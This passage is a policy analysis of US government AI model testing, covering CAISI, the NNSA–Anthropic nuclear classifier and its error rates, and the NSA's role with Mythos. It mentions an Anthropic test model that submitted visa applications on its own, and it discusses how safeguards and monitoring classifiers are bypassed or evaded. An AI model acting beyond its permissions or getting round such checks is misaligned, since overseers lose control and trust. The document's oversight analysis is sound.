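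Control had already begun to shift toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

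The arrangement still seemed unsettled by November. ABC News cited two former government officials as saying that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The commerce secretary remains formally responsible for the center, so such an arrangement makes it harder to tell who should be held accountable for a bad test or a suppressed one.

Critics told ABC News they feared political interference, particularly that officials might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Supporters hoped the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics are right about the danger, though CAISI was never very independent, since it has always worked under a cabinet member.

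Britain's experience partly supports the supporters' case. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer describes it as more influential across its government and notes that its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But Britain also gave its institute far more money and staff. Moving three senior people out of a center that may employ only a few dozen could give them more influence but leave fewer people to do the testing.

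### The halt on publishing, and what has resumed

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on June 9. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, said the center was to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of June 2. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online tracker, names Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. NIST had said only that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still secret, so the tracker entry overstates what the public lost when it says the center had published that many.

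The administration's reason makes some sense, because a public report from CAISI could reveal what the June order's classified cyber benchmark was meant to protect. A detailed account of how a model finds software flaws, or of where its safeguards fail, could also help an attacker before anyone has fixed the problem. These are good reasons to delay or edit particular reports, but weaker reasons to stop all of them, including reports on biological safeguards or on models that anyone can already download.

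Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter asking the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had warned American businesses about insecure models. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which fits the later reports about who was managing the center.

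The center resumed publishing within weeks, at least for a Chinese model, when it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. CAISI finished its tests on July 8 and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

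CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model resisted attempts to hijack it or persuade it to break its rules better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but this offers limited protection because someone running a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

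The center has also continued to publish on methods. On November 24 it released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. "Uplift" is what a model adds to what people could already do, and measuring it is central to judging whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

ABC News's statement on November 8 that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Later in the same article, ABC reports more narrowly that members of Congress had been asking since August why reports on the safety of "certain AI systems" had stopped. Most likely, the halt still covers assessments of American frontier models, while work on Chinese models and on test methods can be published. The administration does not seem to have announced such a rule or an end to the June instruction.

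For American models, the public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both credit the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found others and reported them privately, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on one of these models would have no way to know.

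## The TRAINS Taskforce and testing at the Energy Department's laboratories

CAISI's unclassified tests can cover very little of nuclear weapons design. Most of the people who could judge whether a model's answer was right work for the Energy Department and its contractors, and they may not discuss the subject with anyone who lacks a clearance. The TRAINS Taskforce brings experts from other departments to CAISI, and the NNSA has tested some models itself in secret, which together partly make up for this limitation.

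### Why a nuclear test needs cleared testers

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working alone from public sources. The act calls this information Restricted Data. Most government secrets, by contrast, begin when an official decides to classify something.

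This makes an ordinary AI benchmark very hard to build. A good list of questions would reveal which problems a bomb designer has to solve, and the answer key would be part of a design. If the model answered correctly, the transcript might itself be Restricted Data, and the tester would need a classified computer to hold it. A tester without a clearance could not tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a tester can run the model's attack code on a spare machine and see whether it works.

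Zhang and Henderson draw on a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer Howard Morland had pieced the article together from interviews and public material. The Energy Department sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing it, and a federal court granted a preliminary injunction. The government argued that facts already in public could become dangerous in a new combination. Zhang and Henderson think courts would very likely apply the same reasoning to a model that combined public sources into weapons information.

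That seems too confident. The ruling was preliminary and binds no other court, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The act also punishes disclosure only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Still, the legal risk gives a company planning its own nuclear tests a good reason to want the NNSA involved.

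According to Zhang and Henderson, the act lets the energy secretary subpoena a developer if the secretary suspects that its model reveals nuclear secrets. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. Neither official seems to have used these powers against an AI company. The NNSA's known work with developers has been voluntary.

### The taskforce

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI chairs it. The first members came from the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

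The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons design. The other seven are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

The members were to develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The list does not mention AI systems that escape human control, though "and more" could include them.

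Some of the taskforce's members from the laboratories specialize in fields other than weapons. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja told the laboratory's news service that the taskforce would let AI safety experts evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024).

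When the taskforce started, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether its parent institute would survive the change of president. The institute and the taskforce both survived. An update to NIST's notice says that by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The original headline had named six, counting the NSA and the National Institutes of Health separately, so membership may have nearly doubled. The update does not name the new agencies.

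What the taskforce can do is harder to establish. NIST announced no budget for it. Each member was to "lend" its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, so a laboratory that sends a specialist for a month presumably pays for that month with money meant for other work.

NIST's notice also mentions no charter or decision-making rules. No public document establishes which view the developer would hear if the Energy Department's experts thought a model was dangerous and CAISI's experts did not. The 2024 memorandum that prompted the taskforce required agencies to send CAISI their test results, but Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026.

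It also seems that no agency has to help with a test and no official has to respond to a bad result. In May 2026 NIST wrote only that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations. NIST did not say how many of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations had involved other agencies, and the taskforce does not appear to have published any findings under its own name.

Agencies often cooperate under unpublished agreements, so the lack of a public charter is only weak evidence that the taskforce has no rules. However, Congress and the public cannot hold the taskforce to any rules that remain unpublished.

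### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear safeguard

The best-documented testing of an AI model for nuclear risks began before the taskforce existed. In April 2024 the NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. The work took place in a top secret computing environment, with help from Amazon's cloud business. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The NNSA then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025.

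Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found. The public therefore does not know how much those models could have helped a weapons program.

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use the results without revealing them. Anthropic reported that after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the NNSA to share it with Anthropic without disclosing the underlying secrets.

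Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels users' conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign.

Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier. The NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give its customers' conversations to a national security agency. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

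Anthropic announced the result on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). By then the classifier was monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, as what the company called an experimental addition to its safeguards. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### What the published error rates establish

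In the artificial test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

These three figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8 percent of all prompts (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). Of the 300 prompts, roughly 220 were therefore concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were benign.

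The claim of zero false alarms rests on only 80 harmless conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Dangerous conversations are also much rarer in real use than in the test, because hardly anyone asking about nuclear physics is building a bomb. If 10 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, a rate the test cannot rule out, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would then be dangerous.

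In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. This is a sensible approach, since a first filter that uses little computing power is still useful despite fairly frequent errors if a better tool checks what it flags. However, Anthropic published no error rate for real traffic or for the two tools combined.

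The 94.8 percent figure warrants more caution. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list and generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples, so if the agency's experts overlooked a line of questioning, both the classifier and the test would probably miss it too. Anthropic does not say whether it kept the final test prompts separate from those it used to adjust the classifier. It does report that the classifier caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial test, although the red-teamers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

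These numbers measure how well a separate classifier detects questions about nuclear weapons, not what Claude itself knows about them. A classifier also doesn't help with open-weight models, because users can leave it out. This is why Zhang and Henderson worry most about nuclear information embedded in published weights. For those models, the NNSA's secret red-teaming would matter much more than its list of indicators, and it would have to happen before release.

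Even with these limits, the project allowed the NNSA to put its knowledge into a commercial product without declassifying it. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily copy the method. Zhang and Henderson are less sure that informal contacts will work beyond a handful of large developers, and they want a clear process that smaller ones can use.

### The laboratories' work on biology, chemistry and Genesis

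The taskforce's list includes biological and chemical subjects, but the laboratories do not seem to have published anything about testing in these areas comparable to the nuclear project. Los Alamos has studied how models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o could safely help with bioscience research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

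Developers need the laboratories less here, because much of the relevant expertise is outside government. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, describes biology tests from private organizations such as SecureBio and Signature Science. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Outside experts also tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Such wide disagreement on a small panel leaves the chemical risk quite uncertain. Government chemists who know how real weapons programs worked might be able to reduce that uncertainty.

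The same document's summary of catastrophic risks covers chemical and biological weapons and autonomous AI, but has no heading for nuclear weapons. Anthropic may regard the nuclear risk as lower or as the NNSA's responsibility. Readers can examine dozens of pages on biology but almost nothing on nuclear weapons. FedScoop's October report on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISI, shows that the government is willing to have some weapons-related test results published. The government has not found an equivalent for nuclear knowledge, and the law makes it difficult to create one.

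Most of the laboratories' announcements about frontier AI are about using it. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models on a classified network for national security research. Anthropic says Lawrence Livermore has expanded its use of Claude. Engadget reported that, under OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review particular uses and advise on AI safety.

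The Genesis Mission, the department's AI research program, has greatly expanded this work. According to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), the mission will cost $5 billion, and the two New Mexico laboratories will lead 13 of its projects, in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's regular yearly appropriation, though the two sums cover different periods and purposes. The weapons side of the department also takes part. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it had developed with AI and 3D printing, more cheaply and much faster than usual.

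### Tester, partner and customer

The case for combining these roles is mainly practical. To test a model against nuclear secrets, the NNSA has to install it on a classified system, and a laboratory that already runs frontier models on such a system has done much of the difficult setup. Its scientists also learn how to get good results from the models, a skill that testers need. The NNSA has shown no sign of compelling developers to cooperate, so they have to trust it. The NNSA shared its list of indicators after a year of joint work, and it probably would not have given the list to a developer it did not know.

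However, the Energy Department now has a stake in the success of the products it examines. If the NNSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer withdrew it, the laboratories might lose a tool that their own projects relied on. A developer also has a commercial reason to want joint safety work to look successful, since it can use that work in its ordinary marketing. In a statement about joining the Genesis Mission, for example, Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department while describing its hopes for a larger partnership.

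There is no public evidence that the NNSA has softened a finding, but the findings are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed.

The conflict is probably mildest for nuclear weapons. Preventing their spread is part of the NNSA's mission, so a model that leaked weapons secrets would undermine the agency's own work. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the testing in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, not for buying AI for scientists. The department has no comparable duty to guard knowledge in biology and chemistry, and it has much to gain from models that speed up research, so testers in those fields would need more protection from the rest of the department.

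Because the government buys from the companies whose models it tests, disputes unrelated to safety can also interrupt testing. In late February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the technology. A review that broad could easily include the nuclear work. In *Can your lab still use Claude?*, Buntz (2026) found federally funded laboratories unsure whether they could keep using the model. The department does not seem to have announced a decision, so it is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Anthropic's models or helps maintain the classifier.

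If officials distrust a supplier, it makes sense to ban purchases from it, but much less sense to extend the ban to testing, because everyone else can still use a model that the government has stopped buying. An explicit exemption for safety evaluations would fix this with almost no downside.

Congress has separated promotion from oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress passed a law that split up the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison is imperfect because the NNSA can only advise on AI, not regulate it. A bill in Congress would make the comparison much closer by making testing at the Energy Department mandatory, which would give the department power over companies whose models its own laboratories use every day.

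## The NSA's AI Security Center and the intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), like the Energy Department, tests AI models that it also wants to use. Its conflict of interest is greater because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer networks. In 2026 the NSA gained experimental use of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking. The June executive order let the NSA's director decide which new models count as "covered frontier models". The other intelligence agencies have a smaller role, mostly through the director of national intelligence.

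### The center and its legal basis

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reported that the center grew out of a study and brought together AI security work the agency was already doing. Nakasone placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. There, the NSA works with private industry and international partners to protect military suppliers, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*.

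The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now uses the administration's preferred term for AI. It defines the center's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". These correspond roughly to an attacker slipping false data into a model's training, tricking a working model into a harmful action, and extracting secrets from it.

Much of the center's public output is guidance. In April 2024 it joined CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries in publishing *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide for organizations that run AI systems someone else built. In May 2025 it published a guide to protecting AI training data. Private companies don't have to follow this guidance. The NSA director can issue binding security directives, but only for national security systems, meaning classified and military networks.

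Congress established the center in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, giving it a basis in statute that CAISI lacks. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* summarizes the center's duties as writing guidance on defending AI against attacks and promoting secure adoption of AI in national security systems and among military suppliers. An earlier bill, which AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* lists as defunct, would also have provided a research test bed and given qualified researchers access to proprietary models.

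Congress later added guidance on preventing foreign governments from stealing AI technology. The law also allows the center to perform any other function the NSA director considers appropriate, which is probably broad enough to cover testing commercial models for dangerous abilities. But Congress did not list such testing, and the director does not seem to have had it in mind. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, from early 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked Rudd, then the nominee for director, what other functions he was considering for the center. Rudd wrote about identifying which AI capabilities most needed protection and did not mention testing models, though within months Trump made him responsible for judging them.

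### Securing models, testing them and using them

The center's name describes one job, but the NSA does three that are easily confused.

*Securing* an AI system means preventing people from attacking or stealing it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security gave the center more of this work. The tasks due within 120 days include partnerships with companies on threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, personnel vetting and data center security (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The partnerships are also meant to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that companies can decline to take part. It also says that the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had the same 120 days, until early October, to write a joint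 strategy for managing AI risk.

In 2024, Biden assigned the center classified cyber testing of AI models, to find out what someone could do with them. The NSA is now helping to write the classified benchmark described in the June order. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, says the center also works with CAISI on evaluations.

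The main use of a model in intelligence work is to get through data faster. The NSA collects enormous quantities of intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said AI could soon help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information, which now takes them days or weeks.

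With a model like Mythos, all three jobs can involve the same software. NSA staff could help Anthropic protect the model's weights from spies, measure whether the model can break into a well-defended practice network, and then use it to break into a real network in another country. The last two might require nearly identical commands, but intelligence officers would keep their access to the foreign network instead of just recording a score.

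### Mythos and "all the models"

By May 2026 the NSA was testing Mythos, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. Anthropic had held the model back from full public release because of its hacking ability. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that month that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, because the government's "real computational brains" work there. Officials were then disputing whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should evaluate models, and Himes wanted Commerce to have a role too.

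Himes was right that the NSA needs early access to models, since it cannot defend military networks against a tool it has never seen. But this does not mean the NSA should judge models on the public's behalf, because another agency can evaluate a model while the NSA has early access to it.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking extensively with developers. He did not name any companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. A company that runs the service may be able to see the NSA's queries and can cut off its access. If the NSA has its own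 copy on a classified network, the company probably loses both abilities.

Current and former officials told *The New York Times*, according to Defense One, that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA was thus already using the same model, within one experimental program, for defense and to prepare for possible offense, under exceptions to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

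Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic. Horizon describes a joint study by the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command, on how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Local copies of the models would make a sudden loss of access less likely.

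The White House told developers in August that the voluntary testing program would exclude open-weight models. The NSA can still download these models after release, so it loses only early access, but early access is most valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### The case for and against an intelligence agency as tester

The NSA's best qualification for testing the hacking ability of AI models is its own skill at hacking. Testers who cannot break into a well-defended system themselves will struggle to design a test that separates a good hacking model from an exceptional one. Horizon credits the agency with some of the strongest technical cyber talent in the government, whereas CAISI can probably afford only a few dozen staff across all the subjects it covers.

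The NSA's staff also have clearances, so they can test a model against a replica of a classified network and discuss the results with the people who run the real one. And they know what foreign hackers can already do. If a model writes an attack that Russian intelligence has used for years, the model adds little to the danger from Russia, though it may add a lot to the danger from a criminal gang. An outside tester often could not tell which attacks were new.

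These advantages all concern cyberattacks, so they are not evidence that the NSA would be good at judging whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

One objection to having the NSA do the testing is that outsiders cannot act on classified results or check them for mistakes. The agency can reduce this problem by releasing unclassified versions of its findings. Rudd told senators that the NSA had made progress in sharing foreign threat information with AI companies, and he promised to continue. But that information is about who is attacking the companies, which the NSA has an obvious interest in telling them, and it is harder for the agency to share a finding about a dangerous ability that it would like to use itself.

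The NSA's missions conflict. Its mission statement lists cybersecurity alongside signals intelligence and support for "computer network operations". Its director also leads Cyber Command, an arrangement Rudd defended as a way for one commander to set priorities for both organizations. It isn't clear which way the conflict would bias a test. The NSA might exaggerate a model's danger to delay others' access to a powerful tool. It might also withhold a weakness in the model's safeguards because foreign targets use the same model, or treat a developer leniently because it needed the developer's cooperation.

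The limits on domestic activity seem easier to deal with. The NSA's security duties center on national security systems and military suppliers, and surveillance law restricts what it may collect about Americans. The agency can test a model without seeing customers' conversations or controlling a commercial network. The danger is that its access to a model could gradually expand to include users' data. Kosiba said humans would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but a written ban on receiving user data would protect users better because outsiders could hold the NSA to it.

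Foreign customers have a specific reason to distrust the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a method for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method, and NIST dropped it the following year. There is no public evidence that the NSA has asked a developer to alter an AI model, but a German bank could reasonably wonder whether the agency had altered an American model while it had access. OpenAI and others have argued for a civilian evaluator, according to Horizon, and they were presumably thinking partly of such customers.

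### How the government handles secret software flaws

The NSA has faced a similar conflict for decades. When its staff find a software flaw unknown to the manufacturer, they can report it so that it gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

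Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and the Chinese military use. Under the charter, the process would work as follows:

1. The NSA submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, which include Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security.
3. Agencies with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object.
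4. If Homeland Security objects on behalf of the hospitals, specialists have seven business days to find a consensus.
5. If they fail, an interagency board decides, by vote if necessary. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason for secrecy.

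The process has weaknesses. The NSA runs the secretariat, the deliberations are mostly secret, and agreements with companies or foreign partners can limit what the government may disclose. A bad decision can also do great harm. Before the 2017 charter, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals, among many other victims.

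Even so, the charter gives a formal vote to agencies that represent hospitals and banks, and it publishes the criteria. There is no equivalent public process for what the NSA learns about AI models.

Some of that knowledge would fit the existing process. If a model finds a flaw in a router during an NSA test, the flaw should go through the same steps as one found by a human. But the deadlines are designed for a manageable number of cases, and a capable model might find hundreds of flaws in a week. A confidentiality agreement with the developer could also exclude some of them from the process.

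The charter was written with hardware and software flaws in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers a way to make an AI model ignore its safeguards. If the NSA learned how to do this to an American model, telling the developer would protect the public, while keeping the method secret might help the NSA exploit a foreign group's use of that model. The president could settle whether the charter applies by amending it, without new legislation.

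### What Congress can oversee

Moving tests to the NSA also changes which members of Congress see the results. Rudd acknowledged that the agency must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities. He also noted a process for sharing especially sensitive information only with select congressional leaders.

Evaluating a commercial product is not clearly an intelligence activity, so a reluctant agency might read this duty narrowly. The committees could prevent that by using the annual intelligence authorization act to require reports on model testing, as they did to amend the center's duties.

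Members of the intelligence committees can see classified results that most of their colleagues cannot, but they can rarely discuss those results in public. When Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, he could cite the center's published findings on DeepSeek. A senator who thought a classified NSA test was poor would find it much harder to make the case openly.

### The director of national intelligence and the Super Intelligence Force

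The director of national intelligence gives Congress a yearly assessment of worldwide threats. In the June memorandum, Trump also made the director the lead for setting priorities on foreign AI. According to Horizon, this covers adversaries' models, how adversaries use them, and foreign policies that could threaten American security. CAISI can test a Chinese model after its release, but only intelligence agencies are likely to learn about a model that a foreign military keeps secret.

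This work predates Trump's second term. MeriTalk's *White House unveils AI guidance for national security bolstering AISI* reported that Biden's 2024 memorandum made intelligence on competitors' operations against the AI sector a top-tier priority. But an executive order bars the agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. They can warn OpenAI that foreign spies want its model weights, for example, but cannot steal a Chinese developer's training methods for the company.

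The director has little power over American companies, and some senators want to make the limits explicit. An intelligence authorization bill in Congress has a section about the director headed "No police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers".

Jay Clayton, the current director, nevertheless chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members. None of the named members comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, although those departments have much of the government's experience with testing models and protecting infrastructure.

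*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority, but some of its members have their own powers. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives the public about its products' safety.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this set a 120-day deadline of February 12, 2027. By then the Force has to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities that also determines what the federal government is responsible for. The Force could therefore recommend a new division of labor among the departments, but the president or Congress would have to put it into effect.

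At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include AI systems escaping human control, a risk that is not in the published testing assignments.

The choice of authors is less reassuring. Horizon's guide, written in June, names Sacks as the council's co-chair and lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as members. Sacks would help oversee the study and then help the Force decide what to do about it. Some other council members have a great deal of money at stake in the outcome.

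The Force's leaders have also warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" when something goes wrong. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed in September. According to a White House account, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the leaders' warning.

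Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this arrangement well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked the new body's rules could leave.

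## The June 2026 executive order: who decides which models are reviewed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, making the NSA's director responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to warrant government review before release. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, even though its AI center, CAISI, had experience testing models. Officials had spent the previous month arguing over which agency should test models and how much the government should ask of developers.

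### The contest of May 2026

The dispute arose from the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, national security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than civilian standards bodies, should evaluate such models before release.

By early May several plans were circulating. Under one, described in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the Pentagon would safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments used. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release.

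Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a third plan, a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted. The Washington Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quoted one person who called the struggle between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight". *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) relayed the Post's explanation that Commerce had taken down its page on CAISI's new testing agreements because of "sensitivity" at the White House.

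Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help assess models but should not be in charge of the work, because no single agency has all the necessary expertise. Representative Jim Himes took much the same view, asking that Commerce keep a role. Most accounts of the dispute rely on unnamed officials, and several trace back to the same Post story, so they are better evidence that there was a dispute than of anyone's exact position.

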